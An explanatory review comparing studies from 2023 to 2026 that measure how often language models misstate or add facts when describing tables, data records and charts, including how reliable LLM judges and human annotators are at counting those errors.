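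This task was also easier than finding errors in a new text, such as a weather forecast, because the judge was told that something was wrong and had a correct answer to compare with.

In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek consider LLM judges to have limited reliability for data-to-text generation, especially on statements that require an inference. Language models also have trouble with unusual kinds of text. Dušek describes their performance as very inconsistent on the hotel highlights, where crowd workers had also struggled.

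Newer judges can do much better when the task is well defined, as in the small *ChartFI* test on chart descriptions. But most detailed comparisons with human annotators involve models from 2023 to 2025. The strongest current models are probably better at finding errors than these studies suggest, but the models whose text they check have also improved, and their remaining errors are harder to find.

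According to Dušek, 44% of the evaluations by language models in a recent survey had no human check. Nobody knows how many of the errors counted in those evaluations are real.

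## How often models err on tables and records

The most detailed human count of errors in text about tables and records dates from early 2024 and covers models that few people still use. Later studies test better models, but they rely on LLM judges or count only one type of error.

### Fresh data from five public sources

For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek wrote a program called Quintd that downloads data from public sources, and ran it between November 2023 and January 2024. It collected 200 records of each of five kinds, half for development and half for the test:

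- **Weather:** five-day forecasts in three-hour steps for randomly chosen towns, from OpenWeather.
- **Phones:** technical specifications from GSMArena.
- **Ice hockey:** scores by period, from a sports data service.
- **Health:** one series of values over time, such as life expectancy in Djibouti, from Our World in Data.
- **Entities:** two to ten facts about a company, country, film or person, from Wikidata.

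Three open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each wrote a text for all 500 test records. All four models received the same prompt, without examples. The researchers then hired 100 crowd workers, who each checked 20 texts, one by each model for each kind of data. That made 2,000 checks for 2,000 texts, so most texts had only one annotator. The median worker took 47 minutes, or a little over two minutes per text.

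The overall error rates, 76% to 86% of texts for the open models and 61% for GPT-3.5, led Kasner and Dušek to conclude that models at the time made too many errors for practical use without further training. The share of texts with an error varied widely between kinds of data:

| Data | Llama 2 | Mistral | Zephyr | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 90% | 92% | 90% | 75% |
| Ice hockey | 89% | 88% | 76% | 76% |
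| Health | 88% | 86% | 85% | 57% |
| Phones | 74% | 73% | 61% | 57% |
| Entities | 87% | 67% | 66% | 38% |

Many of these errors were serious. In one hockey game, Kristall Saratov lost 1–5 at home to HC Norilsk. Llama 2 wrote that Saratov had won "with a final score of 1-5". Mistral wrote that Saratov had won 1–0 and then, in the same text, that Norilsk had won 3–1. Zephyr called the game a 5–0 victory for Norilsk before giving the correct score. Only GPT-3.5 got the result right throughout.

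### Misreading and adding

The kind of data also affected which errors the models made. These are the average numbers of errors per text for the three open models, calculated from the crowd workers' annotations:

| Data | Contradictions | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Health | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Ice hockey | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Phones | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Entities | 0.1 | 1.0 |

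Weather and health records consist mostly of numbers, which the models often misread. For example, a weather record gives the amount of rain in a three-hour period under the label "3h", and Llama 2 turned this into rain that "will last for 3 hours". The forecasts were also the longest texts, but length only partly explains their errors, since the open models made about 4.7 errors per 100 tokens in forecasts and 1.5 in phone descriptions.

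When describing entities, the models rarely contradicted the few facts they were given, but they added others. Mistral and GPT-3.5 each described the company Driven Brands in one sentence, as an American business in automotive services. Llama 2 added that the company was founded in 1996, has its headquarters in Charlotte, North Carolina, and owns brands such as Maaco and Meineke.

This example also shows how uncertain the counts are. The crowd worker marked parts of Llama 2's first and last sentences as not checkable but left the founding year and headquarters unmarked. GPT-4, which checked the same texts, did the reverse. In one of Mistral's forecasts, a worker marked the phrase "3-hour precipitation" as not checkable for one day and as incorrect for the next, while GPT-4 accepted it both times. The workers saw the weather data as an interactive graph, and two minutes is a short time to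 compare that graph with a five-day forecast.

### What fresh data protects against

The weather forecasts and hockey results were at most weeks old when the researchers collected them, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. But some of the phones had come out years earlier, and many of the companies, countries and films were well known. A model could therefore fill gaps in those records from memory, as Llama 2 seems to have done with Driven Brands. No model could have memorised a good text for any of the records, though, because they were newly downloaded and nobody had written one.

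Newly collected test data can also end up in the training data of later models. Kasner and Dušek published their records and the models' outputs, so any model trained after that could have been trained on them. Song and colleagues reused the 2024 test records when they tested newer models in 2026, although they had run the same download program to collect more records for training. This probably matters less than it would for a test with answers, because there are no reference texts to memorise and a model that had learned the published outputs would mostly have learned other models' mistakes. FreshTab's comparison of old and new tables also showed no sign that familiar data made the texts more faithful.

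### Newer models on the same records

Song and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, all from April 2025. As in 2024, the models received instructions but no examples. GPT-5.1 marked the errors, using the same four categories as the crowd workers. The table gives errors per text and, in brackets, the share of texts with at least one error.

| Model | Entities | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health |
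|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 (11%) | 0.37 (26%) | 0.76 (49%) | 1.05 (57%) | 0.53 (38%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 (33%) | 0.63 (47%) | 2.53 (92%) | 0.49 (34%) | 0.99 (61%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 (22%) | 0.59 (40%) | 3.37 (98%) | 1.17 (69%) | 1.20 (73%) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 (46%) | 1.38 (73%) | 6.10 (99%) | 1.22 (71%) | 2.11 (87%) |

Weather data was still the hardest for every Qwen3 model. GPT-4.1 did worst on phones, with 1.05 errors per text, of which 1.04 were unsupported statements. Across the five kinds of data, it rarely misread a value but often added unsupported statements, which made up about 70% of its errors.

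The larger Qwen3 models weren't always more faithful. In texts about ice hockey, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters cut contradictions from 0.30 to 0.07 per text but doubled unsupported statements from 0.27 to 0.54. The total hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that would miss that the larger model reads the scores much better.

Averaged over the five kinds of data, 36% of GPT-4.1's texts had an error, as did 61% of GPT-3.5's in 2024. These figures can't be compared directly, even though both are shares of texts written from the same records, because GPT-5.1 marked the errors in GPT-4.1's texts and crowd workers marked those in GPT-3.5's. Changing the judge can change the rate a lot. GPT-5.1 found errors in 34% of Qwen3 32B's phone descriptions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's second judge, found them in only 10% of the same texts. On health data, Gemini's rate was higher,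 at 79% compared with 61% for GPT-5.1.

Gemini didn't check GPT-4.1's texts, so their only judge was a model from the same company. Song and colleagues also didn't score the texts' coverage, so some of GPT-4.1's advantage could come from including less information.

### Training on other data

Song and colleagues also tried to lower the error rate through training, without any human-written texts for the five kinds of data. They first tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a specific task. They used about 40,000 examples from WebNLG, each pairing facts with a human-written text, and rewrote the facts in the test records' file formats.

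In their second method, distillation, the researchers had the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model write texts for the development records, then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on those texts. To get more training texts from only 100 records of each kind, they cut the records into smaller ones. A hockey record, for example, has eight parts, which can be combined in 255 ways. They also changed some values or swapped them between records. The last row of the table shows the small model trained on both the cut and the altered records.

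| Model | Entities | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, prompted only | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 1.7B, prompted only | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| 1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning improved the large model on everything except phones. Song and colleagues suspect that the original model had already learned a lot about phones and that training on WebNLG made it use this information less. The small model got worse on everything except entities, the data most like WebNLG. The small model's forecasts grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767. They contained nearly three times as many errors each, but errors per 100 tokens fell from 4.8 to 2.2.

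The distilled model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on four of the five kinds of data, despite being small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It averaged 0.05 unsupported statements per text, compared with about 0.4 for GPT-4.1, but it averaged 0.9 contradictions, compared with 0.1 for GPT-4.1. Nearly all its contradictions were in weather forecasts, where it couldn't reliably read the long tables of numbers and made about six times as many errors as GPT-4.1.

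On average, distillation worked less well with 500 real records of each kind than with 100 that were cut up. However, cutting had an advantage in this comparison because it produced far more training texts. For entities, the small model trained on over 65,000 texts from cut and altered records but only 500 from the larger set of real ones.

The coverage check compared the best distilled model for each kind of data with three others, on a scale from 1 to 5. In GPT-5.1's ratings, distillation raised coverage of phones from 3.20 to 3.85 compared with prompting the same small model, while errors fell. Coverage of entities and ice hockey also rose slightly, so omissions can't explain most of the drop in errors. Coverage of weather fell from 2.78 to 2.57, so part of the improvement in forecasts may come from leaving things out. Song and colleagues' conclusion that the distilled model covers more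 than the untrained one therefore doesn't hold for weather. On health, the distilled model scored 2.94 and the large model 3.41.

### Checking the judges

Three of the researchers marked errors by hand in 240 texts that four models had written about 60 records, and both LLM judges marked the same texts. The researchers' totals are averages, calculated from the published errors per text.

| Data | Researchers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
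|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 117 | 204 | 286 |
| Ice hockey | 79 | 38 | 56 |
| Health | 70 | 97 | 108 |
| Phones | 63 | 73 | 65 |
| Entities | 36 | 40 | 51 |

Overall, the researchers marked about 365 errors, GPT-5.1 marked 452 and Gemini marked 566. Most of the gap comes from weather, where it is easy for a person to miss a wrong temperature or for a model judge to mark a correct one as an error. On ice hockey, though, GPT-5.1 marked about half as many errors as the researchers.

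GPT-5.1 wasn't more lenient than people overall, so GPT-4.1 probably is more faithful than GPT-3.5 was, and its lower error rate isn't just the result of lenient judging. The size of the improvement is unknown. These 240 texts weren't a random sample, because Song and colleagues chose records for which GPT-5.1 had already found particular types of error. The counts are therefore useful for comparing annotators but not for estimating how often the models err.

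The two judges disagreed most, in relative terms, about unsupported statements. GPT-5.1 marked 80 in the 240 texts and Gemini marked 25, so the estimate of how often a model adds information is about three times as high with GPT-5.1 as with Gemini. Gemini marked more contradictions (371 against 284) and more misleading statements (95 against 35).

The researchers also disagreed with each other about some categories. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the number of errors in each text and for the average number of errors per model.

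| Category | Individual texts | Averages for models |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All errors | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Even these three specialists agreed on which statements were misleading no more often than chance, so a rate for this category alone means very little, whether it comes from people or a language model.

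Song and colleagues report that GPT-5.1's averages for the four models closely matched the researchers', with correlations from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phones and weather. With only four models, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the five does. All five are still high, which is reassuring. The researchers were also annotating a test of their own method, although its advantage over the untrained small model was large on every kind of data.

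### Separating reading from remembering

A model can correctly write that Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, without relying on the record it was given, because the astronaut's birthplace may have been in its training data. A 2024 shared task in the GEM series was designed to distinguish such recall from use of the record. Its English data came in three versions: factual records, counterfactual records with altered facts, and fictional records. If a counterfactual record changed Bean's birthplace to Norway, a model that relied on recall would write "Texas" and contradict the record. If a fictional record described an invented astronaut, the model could not recall his birthplace from training.

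Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, analysed the human ratings of their own entry, in which the language model Flan-T5 ordered the facts and GPT-4 and Mistral then turned them into sentences. The system scored 5.42 on factual data, 5.21 on counterfactual data and 5.35 on fictional data, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher means fewer omissions.

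These differences are small, and the ratings don't show whether the models relied on memory. The organisers released separate scores for the three versions only for omissions. For additions they released one score covering all three, 5.62 for this system, so we can't tell whether additions increased on the counterfactual records. The omissions may have little to do with GPT-4 or Mistral, because Huidrom and colleagues checked the intermediate steps and found that Flan-T5 had sometimes dropped facts before the other models received them.

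*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often models add true facts from memory. It introduced DDR-Bench, a test in which a model explores a large database without being given a question. The model writes its own queries and programs, decides when to stop, and reports what it has found. The three databases contain hospital records, data from wearable devices, and the financial statements of US companies.

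The researchers worried that models might recognise a company or a patient's condition and report facts learned in training, so they renamed columns to make the data harder to recognise. They then searched a sample of 1,850 findings for correct facts that the model couldn't have inferred from its instructions, queries or the results.

| Model | Companies | Wearables | Hospital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
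| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.9% | 0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.6% | 5.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 1.1% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.7% | 0% | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.0% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |

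These rates are low, but the paper's summary understates them. According to the text, most models had a rate of zero and the rest stayed below 5%. In the table, however, every model has an average above zero and two exceed 5%.

The definition is also much narrower than the one in the 2024 study, covering only unsupported statements that happen to be true. In the road-rage output, the claims about the online survey and the driving licences would count, but the wrong percentage would not. Liu and colleagues examined 206 cases in which a model's findings failed to support a known fact, and found models that mistook a downward trend for an upward one or made assumptions the data didn't support. Mistakes like these count toward the rates in the table only if the result happens to be true.

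The sample is too small to rank the models precisely. It averages about 60 findings per model and database, and at that size an observed rate of zero has a 95% interval that extends to 6%. GPT-5.2's rate of 2.9% on hospital records could come from a single case among 35 findings. The gap between the lowest and highest averages may be real, but the order of the first six models could easily change with another sample.

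When writing about the company data, models often explained a financial change by a real event, such as an acquisition, that wasn't in the database. In the hospital data, some models limited the number of rows their query returned, so they received only part of a patient's medication list. They filled in the rest with drugs doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. The check counted these additions only when they were correct, but a doctor reading the report couldn't tell which drugs were guesses and which came from the patient's record.

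Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model added facts from memory and its accuracy on the benchmark, partly because the scoring gave no credit for background events.

### Which models the rates cover

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from December 2025, but the only rate for them is the narrow one from DDR-Bench. The newest models with a rate that covers both contradictions and unsupported statements are GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all from spring 2025. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, averaged 0.28 errors per hockey report and 4.98 per weather forecast by GPT-5.1's count.

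None of the four studies tested a model released in 2026. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only as judges, so their work gives no error rates for text written by those two models. The crowd workers' annotations from 2024 are still the largest human count across all five kinds of data, and the best model they covered was GPT-3.5.

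## How often models err on charts

In 2023, annotators found an error in most chart captions that the leading systems wrote. Later studies test better models but count errors in different ways. For the newest models, a language model usually counts the errors.

### Six systems in 2023

Huang and colleagues collected the CHOCOLATE captions from three small chart models (ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart), from GPT-4 working with DePlot's tables, and from two general models that read the image, GPT-4V and Bard. The small models had already been trained on captions from VisText and Pew, the two datasets in the test. Each system described 100 charts from each dataset. The researchers removed empty and otherwise invalid outputs, leaving 1,187 of the 1,200 captions.

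Seven crowd workers marked which types of error each sentence contained. To qualify, they needed at least 10,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk and had to match the researchers' annotations in two test rounds. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.63, and about 91% of their labels matched the majority vote.

| System | Faulty sentences, VisText | Faulty sentences, Pew | Faulty captions, VisText | Faulty captions, Pew |
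|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartT5 | 74% | 92% | 83% | 93% |
| MatCha | 61% | 83% | 67% | 98% |
| UniChart | 43% | 79% | 48% | 97% |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 51% | 45% | 90% | 83% |
| Bard | 70% | 43% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4V | 37% | 18% | 83% | 50% |

Huang and colleagues report that 81% of the captions by GPT-4V and Bard contained an error. The rate was 67% for GPT-4V and 96% for Bard.

The three specialised models made fewer errors on VisText than on Pew, while the general models made more. GPT-4V still had the lowest share of faulty sentences on both datasets, although UniChart came close on VisText and clearly beat Bard there.

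The systems also made different kinds of errors. On Pew charts, which often have complicated layouts, the specialised models wrote more nonsense and more statements about things that weren't in the chart. The errors from GPT-4V and Bard were mostly wrong details in otherwise sensible sentences.

A simple count of error types can be misleading, because a system that never mentions trends can't make errors about them. Huang and colleagues therefore took 30 captions per system and dataset and looked only at the sentences that made a given kind of statement. The table shows how many of those sentences made that kind of statement incorrectly.

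| System | Values, VisText | Values, Pew | Labels, VisText | Labels, Pew | Trends, VisText | Trends, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniChart | 3 of 9 | 15 of 29 | 10 of 34 | 14 of 30 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 1 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 34 of 66 | 33 of 67 | 30 of 67 | 10 of 29 | 8 of 26 | 6 of 13 |
| Bard | 47 of 69 | 40 of 105 | 34 of 49 | 23 of 83 | 14 of 32 | 2 of 18 |
| GPT-4V | 17 of 42 | 10 of 122 | 17 of 51 | 11 of 122 | 11 of 53 | 2 of 12 |

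Errors of degree, such as "sharply" for a gentle fall, looked rare in the overall counts only because the captions seldom described the size of a change. GPT-4V described it in 17 sentences about VisText charts and got it wrong in 4 of them.

### Do printed values help?

Pew charts usually have their values printed on them, and VisText charts are simpler in structure. Huang and colleagues suggest that general models are good at using printed numbers, while specialised models are good at reading values off an axis. To support this, they drew the same table as two bar charts, one with printed values and one without, and GPT-4V captioned the one with printed values more accurately. This example illustrates their idea, but one pair of charts is too few to test it.

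The counts in the table fit the claim about general models. GPT-4V got values wrong in 40% of the relevant sentences on VisText and in 8% on Pew. But Pew charts can also help a model in other ways, such as by stating the trend in the title. The title of Pew's chart on midterm elections says that turnout for three groups reached record lows in 2014, so a model can get the trend right by repeating the title.

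Later work gives better evidence. In the test by He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash read values far more accurately when the values were printed on the same charts, so the labels must have made the difference. *Chartographer* (2026), which tests models on altered versions of charts, reports a similar pattern. It scores only questions that a model had answered correctly about the original chart. GPT-5.4 scored 0.85 on questions that depend on text in the chart and 0.51 on purely visual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 and 0.52, and all seven other proprietary models also did better on the text questions.

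The evidence that specialised models read axes well is much weaker. In the sample, UniChart's captions of VisText charts had only nine sentences with values, and three were wrong. Its poor results on Pew may be due more to confusing layouts than to how it reads numbers.

### When the model already has the numbers

*ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of line charts written by models that received the data and the specification for drawing the chart, but no image. If models erred only because they misread the picture, these summaries should contain very few errors.

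In a first test, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B each summarised 20 charts. The researchers found 199 hallucinations in 1,083 sentences, or 0.18 per sentence. The most common types were:

- **Omitted details:** 22%, such as an important turning point that the summary left out.
- **Wrong trend direction:** 22%.
- **Wrong maximum or minimum:** 13%, often a local peak described as the overall one.
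- **Junk description:** 12%, such as "some countries grow faster and others slower" without naming them.
- **Confused lines:** 10%, such as one company's peak attributed to another.
- **Exaggerated changes:** 9%, such as "significant" for a small fluctuation.

In one example, GPT-4 had the correct prices for Google's shares in its input but placed the peak in 2008 instead of 2007 and said that the price rose throughout 2008, when it was falling. Wrong numbers made up only 3% of the hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to the models rarely attempting a calculation.

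Without the omissions and junk descriptions, which aren't errors of faithfulness, about 131 errors remain, or 0.12 per sentence.

In the main test, six people checked summaries of 75 charts sentence by sentence. GPT-4 averaged 0.48 hallucinations per sentence. ChartInsighter, a system in which several GPT-4 agents call separate programs to analyse the data and then revise the summary together, averaged 0.14. An older system, VL2NL, averaged 1.63, since one sentence can contain several errors. VL2NL's most common error was omission, and it wasn't designed to describe trends, so its score is a poor measure of how often it made false statements.

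GPT-4's rate of 0.48 is also much higher than the 0.18 that it and three other models averaged in the first test. The two tests used different charts and annotators, and the summaries in the main test may have been harder to get right. A rate from this study can't be applied to another set of charts.

### ChartCap and its scores

Before using models to write training captions for ChartCap, Lim and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract information from 100 charts, and people checked the results. On broad tasks, such as identifying the legend or the overall trend, GPT-4o was 96% accurate and Claude was 93%. On precise tasks, such as reading axes and finding the highest point, Claude was 94% accurate and GPT-4o only 68%.

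GPT-4o's main weakness was reading coordinates, which led to wrong maximums and minimums. Claude's errors on the broad tasks were mostly about chart types and titles, because it tended to guess a chart's theme. GPT-4o was therefore more prone to contradictions, and Claude to unsupported statements.

The main ChartCap experiment gives Visual Consistency Scores, which also reward detail and so aren't error rates.

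| Model | Visual Consistency Score on ChartCap |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision 4B, trained on ChartCap | 0.893 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 0.884 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.883 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.849 |
| Phi-3.5-vision 4B | 0.843 |
| ChartGemma 2B | 0.831 |
| ChartInstruct 7B | 0.695 |

Lim and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two captions had fewer hallucinations, with three workers judging each of 100 pairs. On the ChartCap charts, workers preferred the trained Phi model's captions in 56% to 57% of judgements, both against Claude and against the untrained version of Phi. Even if all 300 judgements were independent, the confidence interval for 56% would run from about 50% to 61%, so the result is barely better than chance. The preference over Claude was stronger on VisText, at 64%. These preferences don't show how many errors either caption contained.

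In a separate check of 100 captions written by models without ChartCap training, 20% gave a wrong maximum or minimum, 13% included invented axis information and 7% omitted a data series. These figures are the closest the study comes to an error rate, and they aren't broken down by model.

### People correct Gemini 3 Pro

The clearest recent count by human annotators comes from *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image descriptions in general. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 images, including 200 charts from the example gallery of ECharts, a charting library. Annotators from a professional company corrected each wrong detail and left the rest of the wording alone. A program then compared the original and corrected descriptions to find the errors.

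Of the 200 chart descriptions, 41% contained at least one error (95% interval 34% to 48%). The descriptions averaged 197 words, and annotators corrected 192 places, or about one per description and 0.5 per 100 words. Descriptions of charts contained errors less often than those of posters (90%) but more often than those of nature photographs (26%).

Misread text was the most common problem on charts, so printed labels reduce errors without removing them.

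The researchers chose images they expected to cause hallucinations, which should raise the study's error rate. But the prompts asked for visible facts rather than interpretations, which should lower it, because the model had less reason to add causes or background. A model asked to explain a chart would probably make more unsupported statements.

### Complex scientific charts in 2026

*ChartFI* tests more recent models on harder material. Its 896 charts come from research papers that appeared between January 2024 and February 2026, and exclude simple charts. About two-thirds are figures with more than one chart, and heatmaps are the most common type. Every model received the same instruction to write a paragraph of at least 150 words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the paragraphs.

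The table gives the share of insights that the judge considered wrong (1 minus the Faithfulness score) and the Coverage score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Wrong insights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 13.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 14.1% | 0.29 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 18.7% | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.5% | 0.25 |

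GPT-5.4 had the lowest error rate and the highest coverage, so its low error rate didn't come from leaving out more than the other models did. Typical errors were matching a colour to the wrong category and misreading the height of a bar or the position of a line, especially when the chart had no printed values. One misread value could then lead to a wrong comparison or a wrong maximum.

The descriptions that the researchers used to compare checking methods had about 59 points to verify each. If GPT-5.4's descriptions contain a similar number of insights, an error rate of 5% means about three errors in each description.

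The true rates could be higher, because the judge may miss errors. *DetailVerifyBench* also tested whether models can find the mistakes in Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge in *ChartFI*, marked only 12% of the wrong words across all five kinds of image, and 37% for misread text, the most common error on charts. The test is strict because the model has to mark the exact words, and most of the errors were on film stills and posters. The judge did much better in *ChartFI*'s own check, but some of those descriptions came from weaker models, whose errors are often more obvious. If the judge misses more errors in good descriptions than in bad ones, the leading models' advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

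The 0.3-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash is too small to rank one above the other, particularly because the judge is another Gemini model. The gap between these two and Llama 4 Scout is much too large to dismiss for those reasons.

### Interpretations that go beyond the chart

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) examines how chatbots explain charts to beginners. Claude's interpretations went beyond what the chart showed more often than Gemini's did, and the researchers found 13 insights in Claude's answers that didn't come from the chart. For example, Claude claimed that a trend made Japan one of "the clear winners of the 1970s oil crisis era", which readers can't confirm from the chart.

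*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) examines 1,224 descriptions of 102 visualisations, written by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Each description labels its claims as direct, derived or speculative. Where source data were available, the researchers checked whether the numbers in "direct" claims matched values in the data, allowing a difference of 0.5 or 2%, whichever was larger. The share of matching numbers is not a faithfulness rate, because this check can detect invented numbers but cannot detect a real number attached to the wrong item. For example, a claim that 4% of drivers had received a rude gesture would pass because 4% appears in a chart about road rage, although it belongs to a different bar.

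### Questions the chart can't answer

A question about a chart can also lead a model into an error that it might not make when describing the chart. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,062 questions about scientific charts for *ChartHal* with the help of o4-mini and had experts check them. More than three-quarters of the questions have no valid answer. For the road-rage chart, such a question might ask for Canada's figure, which the chart doesn't include, or ask why more drivers made rude gestures than received them, which is a false premise. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was free of hallucination.

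| Model | Normal questions | Missing information | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 31% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 67% | 12% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51% | 70% | 19% |

GPT-5 did best of these four on normal questions but usually accepted a false premise. More time to reason hardly changed its overall score of 34%. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest overall score, 54%, mainly because it was better at recognising that information was missing. With a different mix of questions, GPT-5 could have had the highest score.

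A model describing a chart can leave out a value it can't read, but a model answering a question about the chart may need that value. GPT-5's 34% score on chart questions therefore doesn't mean that 66% of its chart descriptions would contain an error.

### Which trends hold across the studies

The studies that give an error rate for whole descriptions differ in almost every part of the calculation.

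| Study | Input | Who marked errors | Unit | Do omissions count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Image, or a table extracted from it | Crowd workers | Sentence or caption | No |
| *ChartInsighter* | Data table and chart specification | Six trained participants | Hallucinations per sentence | Yes |
| *DetailVerifyBench* | Image | Professional annotators | Description, or place corrected | No |
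| *ChartFI* | Image | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Insight | No, coverage is separate |

General models have almost certainly become more faithful since 2023. GPT-4V made an error in 18% of its sentences about Pew charts and 37% of those about VisText charts. GPT-5.4 made errors in 5% of its insights, on much more complex charts. That is equivalent to errors in about 14% of sentences (1 − 0.95³) if each sentence contains three insights and errors are independent. The human count also suggests improvement, with errors in 41% of Gemini 3 Pro's long descriptions compared with 67% of GPT-4V's captions. No study has tested the old and new models on the same charts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

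In every study that looks at unlabelled values, models have trouble with them, from GPT-4V in 2023 to the models in *ChartFI*. Models also often get trends and extremes wrong, even when they have the data table, so better vision would prevent only some of the errors.

The evidence is weaker for a simple ranking of models by size or type. UniChart wrote fewer faulty sentences about VisText charts than Bard did, and people slightly preferred a trained 4-billion-parameter model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leading proprietary models had a clear advantage in *ChartFI*, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only about one percentage point better than Qwen3.5 27B.

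The newest models with an error rate for full chart descriptions are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen3.5 models, all from early 2026, but their rates rely on a single LLM judge. The newest model with a rate based on human annotation is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025.

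## How prompts, input formats and training texts change the rate

A developer who can't switch to a better model can still change the instructions, the layout of the data or the training texts. Any of these can affect how often the model makes errors, but few studies change only one of them and have people count the errors.

### Comparing two prompts fairly

To test whether adding "Use only the data" to a prompt reduces errors, a developer should have the same model write about the same sources with and without that sentence. The same annotators should then mark both sets of texts without knowing which prompt produced which. If the developer also switches the data from JSON to CSV, nobody can tell which change made the difference.

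*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) applies the same principle when it compares models on ToTTo. Every model gets identical instructions and worked examples. The three-example prompt uses the first three examples from the ten-example prompt, so the longer prompt adds examples without replacing any.

An LLM judge can score the same text differently even when its prompt stays the same. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had two LLM judges score the same 540 texts twice with the same instructions. Kimi K3 changed 9% of its scores and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 11%. The averages barely changed, but if a developer picked out individual texts whose scores had improved, some of those improvements would be random variation.

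A judge that treats two conditions differently can distort the comparison between them, even if it scores every text. Kochelka and colleagues compared texts about true facts with texts about altered facts. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi scored the texts about altered facts 0.05 points lower and DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. On texts that hadn't been used to write the judges' instructions, Kimi agreed with human labels much better than DeepSeek did (a weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.35), so most of DeepSeek's gap probably came from the judge rather than the texts. People should therefore check a sample of texts from each prompt.

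A fair comparison also needs a coverage score, because a new prompt may improve the rate only by making the model say less. A developer who tries twenty prompts should test the best one again on new sources, because its score may be partly luck.

### What Kasner and Dušek noticed

For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek wrote a first prompt, read what the models produced, and adjusted the data and the prompt before the final test. They noticed several problems:

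- **Irrelevant fields:** The models often mentioned identifiers, timestamps and file names, so the researchers deleted these from the data.
- **Missing units:** The models guessed. A guess of Celsius was usually right, but a wind speed could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second.
- **Copied details:** Many records were too long to fit a complete example into the prompt, so the researchers tried a sample text without its data. The models then used names from the sample when describing unrelated records.

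A correctly copied timestamp makes a text awkward but not unfaithful. A model can read every number correctly and still make an error by giving the wrong unit or a name from another record.

Field names such as "homeTeam" needed no explanation, and output quality was about the same whether the models always chose the most probable next word or sampled at random.

Kasner and Dušek also stressed accuracy in the prompt, but the texts still contained many errors, though the request may have prevented others. All these observations come from reading outputs, not from controlled tests. Kasner and Dušek didn't count errors with and without units, or with and without the request for accuracy.

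### Telling the model to trust the data

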